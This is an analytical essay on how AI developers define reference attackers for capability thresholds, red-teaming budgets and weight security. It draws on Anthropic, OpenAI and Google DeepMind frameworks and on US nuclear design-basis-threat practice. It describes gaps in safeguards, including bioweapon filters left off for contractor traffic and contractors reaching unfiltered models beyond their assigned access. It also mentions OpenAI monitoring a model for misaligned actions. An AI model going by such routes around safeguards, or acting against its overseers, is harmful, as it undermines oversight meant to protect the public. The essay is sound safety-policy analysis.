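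The named attacker matters more to the verdict when the threat is theft. When a model crosses the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It expects this to require security close to RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic kept its existing security standard, which is weaker than SL4. It thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, but it doesn't believe states are currently making this a priority.

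If the verdict had been that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had trouble making the argument it recommends. That wouldn't necessarily have stopped the release, because since February 2026 the company has treated these recommendations as goals for the whole industry, not as promises it will keep alone. But it would have had to admit publicly that it was falling short of its own recommendation.

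### Mythos 5.1 and a handful of experts

Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and again judged it to be below CB-2. It also used the same extra safeguards as for Mythos 5 to restrict access to the model's more dangerous biology abilities.

The main evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from experts, who each used the model to develop a catastrophic scenario and then rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields, 3 means its help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it is comparable to rare insights from a world-leading expert. The median score among biologists was 2. Of the three chemists, two gave the model a 3 and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

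The May wording is about world-leading specialists, so the lack of any 4s is good evidence that the model is below the threshold. Under either earlier wording, the testers would have had to decide whether a 2 or a 3 amounts to significant help for a trained team. A tool that saves experts meaningful time and sometimes matches a specialist probably helps such a team significantly.

A repeat of the crop-protection exercise gave a more worrying result. Five biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. The two pairs with a plant specialist scored marginally higher than the three with a general microbiologist, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. The best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure. Anthropic and the company that ran the exercise agree that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, and that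 the specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed small technical problems. This result is close to what the May wording describes, but the exercise covered only planning, and the threshold also requires the team to produce and spread the weapon.

Anthropic also asked some of its own science fellows to try to design a harmful agent. The model contributed a lot, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own knowledge to ask useful questions. This is some evidence that people with a scientific background but no specialist training can't yet use the model to produce a workable plan for a novel weapon.

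The verdict is probably right, but it depends heavily on the judgement of very few people. With three chemists, one person's score of 0 lowers the average from about 3 (a specialist) to 2 (a time-saver). Three other chemists might have given noticeably different scores. Before release, METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research, but Anthropic reports no comparable outside assessment of its CB-2 verdict. Anthropic also suspects that the version its experts used, which had no trained refusals, had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released model, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence.

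The automated tests don't match the attacker very well either. On the RNA task, the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A team with millions of dollars could afford to run the model for much longer and repeat the task thousands of times. In a separate version, Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and the reports from earlier attempts, and its scores improved on every measure. Even those limits are a small fraction of what the attacker in the threshold could afford.

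### The case for asking about replacement

The strongest argument for the May wording is that it identifies a bottleneck. If only a few hundred people can lead the development of a novel weapon, and nearly all of them would refuse, most groups that want such a weapon can't start. A model that replaced those people would remove that obstacle for every well-funded group at once. In the population formula, such a model could raise both *N* and each attacker's chance of success.

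Researchers can also test for replacement more easily than for significant help. They can give generalists the model and compare their plans with those of specialists, using a harmless subject such as crop protection. To test for significant help, they need a comparison group without the model, and they have to decide how much help is significant. That bar is also so low for a general research tool that almost every good model might eventually cross it, along with search engines and statistics software. The threshold would then not help a developer decide which models need extra protection.

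However, the May wording leaves out the attackers Anthropic expects Mythos 5 to help. In the invented comparison of novices with expert teams, most of the added attacks came from expert teams, although the model didn't have to replace any specialist. A model like that could stay below CB-2 for years while adding most of its risk through teams that already have the specialists they need.

The wording is also vague about how much replacement is enough. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 may be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but that it can't replace most forms of world-class expertise. This is reassuring about weapons projects that need several rare skills together, because replacing one of them achieves little. It is not reassuring about a project where the only missing skill is in one of those few areas, because a single replacement could be enough.

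The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic changed the wording on 26 May 2026 and judged Mythos 5 under it before the policy's next revision on 8 July. Anthropic may well have had good reasons unrelated to the model, and it added safeguards that the verdict didn't require. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or to keep a model from crossing it. A company that changes a threshold could remove most of this doubt by publishing the verdict on its next model under both the old and new wording.

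### OpenAI's novice and its unaided model

OpenAI's framework defines its High threshold in biology by how much a model helps novices with known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the threshold specifies an attacker, a baseline and a kind of weapon, testers know roughly whom to recruit and what the control group may use.

The 2021 baseline also has a large effect on the verdict because it predates ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. Nearly everything a novice can learn from a chatbot therefore counts as help from the model, even if a dozen rival chatbots would have given the same answer. A fixed baseline keeps a company from excusing a dangerous model on the grounds that its competitors' models are equally dangerous. But it doesn't show whether releasing this particular model adds any risk, which was the main question when OpenAI compared gpt-oss with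 other open-weight models.

At the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI doesn't describe an attacker at all. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human intervention;
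- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI published that statement on 7 August 2026 because it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. It also strengthened protection of the weights and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

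OpenAI's conclusion about Astra and Anthropic's handling of CB-1 follow the same policy, under which the company acts when it can no longer show that a model is below the threshold. This policy makes the threshold's wording more important, because a vague threshold is harder to rule out and so triggers safeguards earlier. If a developer instead waited for proof that a model had crossed the threshold, vagueness would delay its safeguards.

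### What a threshold gains and loses without an attacker

A threshold that names no attacker is quicker to test. Testers don't have to recruit novices, keep a control group away from AI for eight weeks or debate how persistent a terrorist would be. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra in days. The verdict also doesn't go out of date when ordinary people become better at using AI.

A model that crosses such a threshold is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Let *m* be the chance that the model succeeds at an attack when a person gives it only a goal. Anyone who can get access to the model can type in the goal and wait, so

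P(*a* succeeds with the model) ≥ *m* for every attacker *a* with full access

If *m* is high, the dispute over novices and experts hardly matters, because even the least skilled attacker has a good chance of success. But if *m* is low, the inequality gives almost no information about skilled attackers. For example, a model that completes nine steps of an attack and always fails at the tenth has an *m* of zero. A novice may be stuck at that point, while an experienced hacker may complete the attack in an afternoon. A developer that reported only *m* would call the model safe despite the help it gives the experienced hacker.

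Testing whether a model can attack without help is most informative when the model succeeds, because it is then dangerous with every user. A model that fails might still be very useful to expert attackers. The reverse is true of a worst-case test of safeguards, which is most informative when the safeguard holds. OpenAI partly covers this gap with its High level, which models reach earlier. A developer whose only hacking threshold described an unaided model would have no warning of the years in which people and AI are more dangerous together than either is alone.

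A definition that names no attacker also tends to depend on assumptions about one. OpenAI's wording sets no limit on cost, so a model that needed $10 million of computing to find each flaw could count as Critical even though only states and large companies could afford to use it. Testers have to choose how many attempts to allow, which amounts to setting the attacker's budget. They also have to decide which systems count as well protected, which in practice means deciding which attackers those systems can already keep out.

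Two developers take an intermediate approach, with thresholds that compare the model with human experts. Anthropic's May wording uses the specialist whom the model might replace. According to Zhang, Meta's framework refers to work that would take expert teams a month or more on average, and that the model makes possible at significantly lower cost or in less time. Developers can find and time experts more easily than they can find people who resemble terrorists. But this comparison measures the model's capability, so the developer still needs a separate estimate of how many people would misuse a model that capable.

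A threshold that names no attacker works better for hacking than for biology. A model with internet access can carry out every step of a cyberattack in software, so it makes sense to test what it can do alone. In biology, a person still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, unless the model controls an automated laboratory. A biology threshold that required the model to do everything itself would have classed Mythos 5 as safe by a wide margin, even though Anthropic expects the model to raise an expert team's chances of success.

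Even in hacking, a developer has to consider attackers again once a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI responded to its finding on Astra by protecting the weights more strongly, testing its safeguards harder and watching for misaligned behaviour by the model itself. Stronger weight protection mainly helps against skilled thieves, while refusals and filters have to prevent misuse by anyone with an account. OpenAI had to make assumptions about who would try to steal the model and who would try to misuse it to decide how much of each protection was enough, but its statement doesn't include them.

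## Whether one safety case needs one attacker or several

OpenAI's statement on Astra doesn't describe who might steal the model or who might misuse it. A developer that described both groups would also have to decide whether the two descriptions must match. A safety case combines several claims, and each can be true for one attacker but not another.

### Attackers in a safety case for inability

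*Safety case template for frontier AI* shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add an unacceptable amount of cyber risk. The developer makes this top-level claim without specifying an attacker, then states how people will get access to the model, for instance through the company's servers or as a download, which already limits what an attacker can do with it. The developer then separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from new ones. It can test for the familiar kinds but has to monitor for new ones after release, assuming it will detect them before any attacker does serious damage.

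The attacker first appears explicitly in the risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The AI model counts as helping only if it raises the non-expert to the level of a higher tier, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer should test at least the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If the AI model can't enable these, the template treats danger from the other risk models as unlikely.

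This is the weakest inference in the argument, because a model that can't turn a beginner into an apprentice may still complete the one step an expert is stuck on. Measuring help in tiers also misses help to the most capable attackers. An elite state team has no higher tier to reach, so by this definition no model could help it, even one that let the team attack ten times as many targets. *Safety case template for frontier AI* lists as future work a measure that would count larger or more frequent attacks.

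The developer then replaces each risk model with tasks that it can safely test, such as one set of hacking puzzles for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. The pass marks depend on the attacker, because the developer has to know how non-experts and apprentices would score with only an internet search. Ideally it recruits such people and measures their scores, although they may be less determined than real attackers. The developer has a commercial incentive to pick puzzles that its model does badly on, so outsiders should check the selection.

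Choosing between a human trial and an automated test involves an assumption about the attacker. In a human trial, people get help by chatting with the model. In an automated test, the model works as an agent with tools, and somebody has to build that agent. A technically skilled attacker might build one and get much more from it than from a chat window. A developer who uses the automated test is therefore assuming a second, more skilled attacker. If the agent fails, this assumption is cautious, because a beginner's version would presumably fail too. If it succeeds, the developer still has to find out whether a beginner could have built it.

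### Attackers in a safety case for safeguards

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses the same novice attacker nearly everywhere, including in the harmful requests, the red team and the estimate of the attacker's patience. This makes the argument easy to follow but narrow, since it covers neither trained biologists nor thieves. The UK AI Security Institute's principles also exclude theft, so a developer that follows them needs a separate argument about theft. A different team may write that argument and assume a different attacker.

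Shah and colleagues begin with a simpler argument. If a developer's own testers can't use the model to cause a harmless equivalent of the harm, outsiders shouldn't be able to cause the real one. They call this argument naive because an outsider may try much harder than the testers did. They also acknowledge that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that researchers don't yet know how to convert this difficulty into a level of risk. Any conversion would require estimating how many people would try that hard.

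Anthropic has applied such an argument to a released model, Claude Opus 4. In May 2025 it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of safeguards and security measures, for the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the safeguards are meant to stop people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Biosecurity experts had advised Anthropic that a model would add to the risk mostly by helping such people repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic therefore designed its filters to prevent sustained help and accepted that they might not block every publicly available fact.

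This design makes sense if the attacker is a beginner who needs help at every stage, but less so if the attacker is a specialist missing one piece of knowledge. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) similarly objects to Anthropic's more recent reasoning on the grounds that an attacker might face only a few obstacles, and a single conversation could remove one of them. Anthropic's choice of attacker thus influenced the design of the filters as well as the tests.

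The ASL-3 rules require red-teaming to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. The rules don't specify the testers' hours, their access or the pass mark. Anthropic says the right pass mark depends partly on how quickly it can detect and repair a failure.

### The same attacker throughout, or one for each route

The argument for using one attacker throughout is that a developer could otherwise pick whichever attacker suits each claim. Suppose tests show that a model teaches an experienced virologist nothing, that its refusals stop a complete beginner, and that a hobbyist hacker can't steal its weights. All three claims may be true. But a biology graduate who is good at using AI might gain a lot from the model and get past its refusals, and none of the tests involved such a person.

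The argument for using several attackers is that different routes to misuse attract different people. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime will usually open an account, whereas breaking into a data centre takes experienced hackers. A developer that assumed a novice throughout would see little need to protect its model's weights. If it assumed a hostile state throughout, it might neglect the model's refusals, because the state could employ its own scientists instead of asking the chatbot.

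Demanding a single attacker would be a mistake, but the objection about convenient choices is still a good one. A developer can meet it by considering every attacker on every route, including ordinary use, theft of the weights and access from inside the company. If it leaves out a combination, it needs a reason that is true of that attacker. Perhaps the attacker would gain little from the model, couldn't use that route, or almost certainly wouldn't try. An uplift trial can support the first reason and a security test the second, but neither gives much evidence for the third.

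Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes fairly close to this approach in its recommendations for the industry. At each capability threshold, the developer's argument covers the same attackers whether they misuse the product or steal the weights, and the list of attackers grows with the model's abilities. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the argument has to cover well-resourced attackers. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, the argument must also cover teams backed by leading states and malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the company's chief executive.

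### When the thief and the user are different people

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on this difference between routes when it recommends security for models that help with weapons. It says a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, but expects the people who would gain most to be less able to steal the model than RAND's OC3 groups.

The reasoning is easier to check as a sum over classes of attacker, like the earlier formula for harm:

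harm from theft = Σ *N*(*a*) × P(*a* steals the weights) × gain(*a*) × *H*(*a*)

Here gain(*a*) is how much the unguarded model raises attacker *a*'s chance of success. If novices have a large gain but almost no chance of stealing the weights, and crime syndicates have a high chance of stealing them but almost no gain, every term is small. A developer can then accept weaker security than it would need against an attacker with both advantages.

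The formula assumes, however, that whoever steals the weights also uses them. Suppose ten criminal groups each have a 1% chance per year of stealing a model and, if they succeed, a 20% chance of selling or publishing it. The chance that other people get an unguarded copy is about 10 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 2% a year, even if none of the groups is interested in weapons.

The security level that Google DeepMind recommends partly addresses this problem. The level, called "2+", is RAND's SL2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and staff who can respond to an intrusion at any hour. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) welcomes the change from earlier versions of the framework, which recommended plain SL2. The argument about who can steal the weights supports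 the old level better than the new one, because the new measures target some of the groups that the argument leaves out.

Google DeepMind assumes a different thief for hacking than for weapons. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but still recommends level 2+. It argues that defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft, so stronger security wouldn't justify the harm to innovation. Using different thieves is reasonable, because the framework gives a reason for each. But the reason for hacking depends on defenders adapting quickly, which a hospital with old software may not be able to do.

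### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which protects the weights, covers many more kinds of attacker than its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic lists who is in scope and who isn't:

| Attacker | Covered? | Reason for leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | Yes | – |
| States using broad, untargeted methods | Yes | – |
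| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Yes | – |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | No separate reason |
| States that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising an insider | No | The model shouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources | No | The same |

The stated reason for excluding states is about uplift, and Anthropic expected further tests to confirm it. A state with its own weapons scientists might learn little from a model that mainly helps beginners. But this reason doesn't apply to an employee acting alone. Many engineers at an AI company have the kind of degree Anthropic gives as an example of a basic technical background. The safeguards are meant to stop people with that background, yet the security standard excludes them if their job gives them access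 to the right systems.

Anthropic calls these employees "sophisticated" insiders but defines them by their access, not their skill, so an ordinary engineer with permission to work on the relevant systems qualifies. To justify leaving such engineers out, Anthropic would have to argue that they are very unlikely to attempt theft or that its other controls would stop them. Some of those controls should help. Anyone who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, these limits would slow a theft and give defenders more time to notice it. But Anthropic described the data limits as preliminary, and it didn't claim that these controls would stop this kind of insider.

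Anthropic's reason for excluding states has also weakened. In August 2026 the company published its second Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company now says that its models may significantly help relevant attackers with novel weapons, although they don't meet its revised threshold. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, finds that the protection of the weights still doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new attack methods. Anthropic now adds that no frontier developer can reliably stop such attackers. This is probably true, but it concerns the limits of security and doesn't support the company's 2025 argument that a theft by a state would add little danger.

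thezvi objects both to leaving states out and to the claim that well-resourced groups gain little help with known weapons. Anthropic reasons that these groups could already make such weapons. The reply is that making a difficult task much easier still matters, and that the argument depends on defining "well-resourced" as already able to do the work. The objection is right that ability and gain are different things. A laboratory that could finish a weapon in five years is more dangerous if it can finish in one. But nobody has measured how large this gain would be for a state, so the objection shows a gap in the argument without showing how much risk it hides.

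Blocking one method of attack can also push attackers toward another. rud.is reports that Anthropic expects stealing model weights to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes it harder to copy a model's abilities from its answers. These safeguards could give more people a reason to steal weights, so a developer that strengthens them should reconsider who might attempt theft, even if its data centres have not changed.

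### Fifty thousand contractors

The same Risk Report disclosed a failure on a route that Anthropic's safety argument didn't cover. AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, and they use the results in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, its filters against biological weapons didn't run on any of this traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

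Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", who have only basic technical training. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. Nobody noticed the problem in the usual reviews because the setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

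Anthropic would not have found this gap just by assuming a stronger attacker. The safeguards were already supposed to stop people with basic training, and some of those people could have reached the model through a route where the safeguards were off. Anthropic admits that its first Risk Report, in February, didn't consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. To find the gap, the company had to ask what other routes the same attacker could take to the model.

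The ASL-3 rules already allowed a developer to give trusted users a version with fewer safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and record-keeping, provided equivalent assurance. The contractors had the access of trusted users without controls of that standard. Google DeepMind's position is that background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with misuse by insiders. That may be true of its employees, but the contractors' case shows that a company also has to know whether everyone with inside access goes through the checks.

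After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people wrote to the models on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

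This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap for a weapons project, although its strength depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised disguised requests. Anthropic also points out that most of the conversations were short. That is less reassuring, because people averaged about 2,660 exchanges each and someone could spread a project over many short conversations.

Few of the contractors were likely to be attackers, which is another reason to think the harm was small. The highest rate in Righetti's estimate was 0.3 attempts a year for every million capable people. At that rate, a group of 50,000 would make only 0.015 attempts a year, even if all of them had the necessary skills. But this figure treats the contractors as a random sample, so it would be far too low if people with bad intentions had sought out the work. It also doesn't cover other kinds of misuse.

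thezvi considers unnoticed gaps like this a likely explanation whenever somebody claims to have got past the filters. If so, the hours that a red team spends attacking the filters may tell a developer little about its greatest weakness. Anthropic itself concluded that similar problems, still unknown to it, were now more likely than it had thought. It raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

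Contractors also caused a smaller incident in April 2026, when a few of them gained access to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview without its biological filters, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. A safety case that divides attackers into customers and hackers would have no obvious place for these contractors, who had some legitimate access and found a way to get more.

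### How hard testers should try

A developer that has chosen which attackers to consider must still decide how much effort to put into its tests. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI*, limited elicitation may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, while a sophisticated one calls for much more thorough elicitation. At the most demanding level, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little benefit.

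The number of attempts is the easiest part to calculate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts, and each attempt costs $1,000 in computing. The attacker's budget then determines how dangerous the model looks:

| Budget | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
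|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 5% |
| $5,000 | 5 | 23% |
| $30,000 | 30 | 79% |
| $100,000 | 100 | 99% |

The first budget is the limit for RAND's amateur class, and the third is about the most that Clymer and colleagues' novice could spend. A tester who allowed one attempt and called the model safe would be right only about the attacker with the smallest budget. The real figures would be lower if attempts tended to fail for the same reason, since a model that makes an error about how a system works on the first attempt may repeat it on every other.

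Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker usually knows at once whether an intrusion has worked, but someone with a hundred biological protocols may need weeks in a laboratory to try each one. A test scored on the best of a hundred answers would therefore overstate what that person could do.

Being caught also limits the attempts. Suppose each one has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance that the developer notices and permanently bans the attacker. In the other 85% of cases, the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

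0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3

More money can't raise it above a third unless the attacker regains access after a ban. But the developer can't ban an attacker who has stolen the weights, so that attacker can keep trying until the money runs out. A test of what stolen weights could do therefore needs to allow the same person many more attempts than a test of the product does.

Testers also have to limit how many tokens the model can use in each attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost $1,000, so even an amateur could afford one. A novice's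 lack of skill is therefore not a good reason for testers to set a small token budget.

Fine-tuning depends more on the attacker's access and expertise. A person who can only chat with a model can't retrain it, so testers assessing that person's capabilities needn't retrain it either. They should retrain it when assessing an attacker who has the weights, whether stolen or published. Anthropic warns that its red-teaming requirement may be difficult or impossible to pass if people have the weights or can fine-tune the model without supervision.

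Testers can't fully reproduce what a state might do. A government may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training material than anything the developer has. *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests compensating by setting cautious thresholds, so that the developer acts before its own tests reach the dangerous level. Google DeepMind accepts that other people may work much harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities, and calls for conservative evaluations. Neither specifies how large the safety margin should be, and the right margin for a lone novice would probably be too small for a state.

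Gekker and colleagues argue that experts should agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation, not after seeing the results. The same rule makes sense for the number of attempts, the number of tokens and the amount of fine-tuning. In the hacking example, a developer that chose the number of attempts after seeing the results could report either a 5% or a 99% chance of success for the same model.

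## Whether the choice can be made on principle

A developer that fixes the number of attempts the attacker gets before running a test can't pick a convenient number afterwards, but it still has to choose one. The same is true of the attacker's budget, skill and access. A sceptic would say that no choice is correct, and that whoever describes the attacker in effect decides which models will pass.

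### The sceptic's case

Attackers differ by degrees, so any line between them is a convention. RAND set the OC2 budget at $10,000, but $12,000 or $15,000 would be just as defensible. Someone can defend almost any budget by taking enough small steps like these.

Developers also know roughly what the result will be when they choose the adversary, because they have tested their previous models and often have early results for the next one. They lose money if that model fails. The sceptic doesn't need to accuse anybody of dishonesty, because people with twenty plausible attackers to choose from will easily find reasons to choose one that their product already stops.

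Outsiders can't easily check the choice of reference adversary, because publishing details of the tests and defences could help a real attacker. The developer is often the only one who can see the evidence, and it also has the most to gain from a favourable reading.

These points are mostly right, but they don't show that one choice is as good as another. A speed limit near a school is also a convention, yet 130 kilometres an hour is clearly too high, even though nobody can prove that 30 is better than 32. Likewise, a test that assumes a would-be bioterrorist has only one afternoon is too lenient, whatever the right figure is. A principle would therefore be useful even if it only ruled out bad choices. The worries about hindsight and secrecy concern who makes the choice and who may inspect it, and rules can deal with those even if the choice itself remains a convention.

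### Past attacks

The most obvious principle is to plan for the kind of attacker who has attacked before. For terrorism, that is a small group with little money. Zhang cites Oftedal's 2015 study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars.

Forty plots is a small sample. Even if all of them had cost less than $50,000, the true share of more expensive plots could be as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. Expensive plots can also do far more damage. Planning for the typical plot would have left out both the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make the nerve agent sarin, which cost about $69 million.

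The record also reflects the tools that attackers had at the time. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that AI developers, unlike established industries with historical precedents, have only limited evidence about how their models might lead to extreme harm. Novices who have always lacked the expertise to attack will be missing from the record, even if a new model is about to supply it.

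Past attacks are a good guide to future ones where attacks are common and methods change slowly, as in burglary. Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to anticipate the first use of a new ability, which is hard to predict from past attacks.

### The class that adds the most expected harm

The population formula suggests a more forward-looking rule, which is to choose the class of attackers through which the model adds the most expected harm. In Righetti's estimate for lone attackers in biology, that class is people with ordinary science or engineering degrees. The rule has the right aim, and the class it selects can change as models improve.

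However, the answer depends on how the analyst divides people into classes. In Righetti's hypothetical future, the yearly number of capable people who try an attack rises by 0.126 among science and engineering graduates, 0.038 among everyone else and 0.009 among trained biology PhDs. If the analyst splits the graduates by subject into four groups with equal shares of the increase, each group adds only about 0.032, and "everyone else" becomes the class with the largest increase, even though the estimate of the overall danger is unchanged.

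A developer that stopped only the leading class would also leave 27% of the increase in place. Adding up all the classes avoids both problems, but the developer is then no longer choosing a reference adversary, and critics can still dispute its guesses about how many people in each class would try.

### Making the attack too expensive

Another approach is to work out when an attack stops being worthwhile. An attacker who cares only about money will go ahead if

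*p* × *G* > *C* + *r* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain from success, *C* the cost of the attempt, *r* the chance of being caught and *L* what the attacker loses if caught. Suppose a criminal group expects $200,000 from a successful extortion, has a 5% chance of success and runs almost no risk of arrest. It should spend up to $10,000 per attempt. Testers would then give their red team about $10,000, because even groups with more money would have no reason to spend more on this attack.

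Only this principle produces a definite budget and a reason for it. It works reasonably well for fraud and extortion, but not for an attacker who isn't after money. Aum Shinrikyo had no prospect of a return on its $69 million. A state that wants a rival's AI model may value it at billions, and the rule then selects an attacker that few companies could stop.

Criminals can also spread the cost of an attack over many victims. A group that spends $300,000 developing a method and uses it on a hundred companies has spent $3,000 per attempt, well below the $10,000 limit in the example. The ransomware group Conti, Zhang's example of a well-funded attacker, reportedly spent about $6 million in one year on salaries, tools and services. A red team budgeted for one victim would miss what such a group could do. AI also lowers *C*, so anyone who uses this rule has to recalculate the budget as tools improve.

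### Attackers whom nobody else will stop

A company could instead plan for the strongest attacker whom no other institution is responsible for stopping. A shopkeeper, for example, needs to guard against burglars but not bombers, because the army is responsible for stopping bombers. American nuclear regulators have used a version of this principle since the late 1970s to choose their reference adversary, which they call the design basis threat.

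The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, describes the attack that every plant must be ready for. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, the public description mentions several well-trained attackers, armed with hand-carried weapons and helped by a knowledgeable insider. A confidential version specifies their number, their weapons, the weight each can carry and the size of their vehicle bomb.

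Each operator writes a plan for defending its plant, and the NRC must approve it. A professional team then stages mock attacks, using only the people, weapons and tactics in the official description. The guards have to keep the attackers from destroying or disabling the equipment that prevents a release of radiation. They don't have to defeat the attackers, because that could require offensive tactics that the law forbids private security forces to use.

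Nuclear plants don't have to withstand an attack by an "enemy of the United States". The NRC adopted that exemption in 1967 with a possible Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind. In 2003 it did not use the exemption to excuse plants from defending against groups like al-Qaeda, but it left defense against air attacks mainly to the federal government. Plants still had to take readily available measures to limit the consequences of an air attack.

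The NRC bases the attacker on intelligence about real groups. For each weapon or tactic, its staff consider who has used it, how often, against what kind of target, whether in a stable country or a war zone, and how easily someone could buy it. When they revised the number of attackers after 2001, they chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because the authorities would be more likely to detect a bigger group before it struck.

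The US Department of Energy applies the same method to its own sites and assumes a stronger attacker where nuclear weapons are stored. It reasons that theft or detonation of a weapon would be far worse than sabotage of a reactor. NRC officials add that a thief has to get out with the material, whereas a suicidal saboteur only has to get in. Either kind of difference, in the harm an attack would cause or in what it requires, could justify assuming a stronger attacker for some AI models than for others.

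### The dispute over cost after 2001

The NRC's revision of April 2003 added attackers and weapons and increased the size of the vehicle bomb. According to INDY Week's *industry clout eases nuke rules*, the number of outside attackers went from three to fewer than six. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, had objected to several parts of the draft:

- Defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. For all 65 sites, that would be $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year.
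- Defending against a violent insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment and $5 million a year for staff.
- Some sites didn't have enough land to keep the larger vehicle bomb at a safe distance.

NRC staff then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and took several weapons off the list, but they kept the violent insider. The NRC's commissioners, who made the final decision, removed two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. They also let plants reduce the insider threat by screening employees.

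NRC officials told GAO that the staff had made the changes after further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not because of industry objections. GAO didn't conclude that the industry had dictated the result, but it thought the process made it look that way, because the same staff assessed the threat and heard the industry's complaints. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private security force could reasonably defend against. One commissioner thought the two weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another wanted to keep one of them on the list because the defence against it was affordable. GAO recommended setting criteria, more or less to limit the commissioners' discretion, and NRC officials said that detailed criteria would have that effect.

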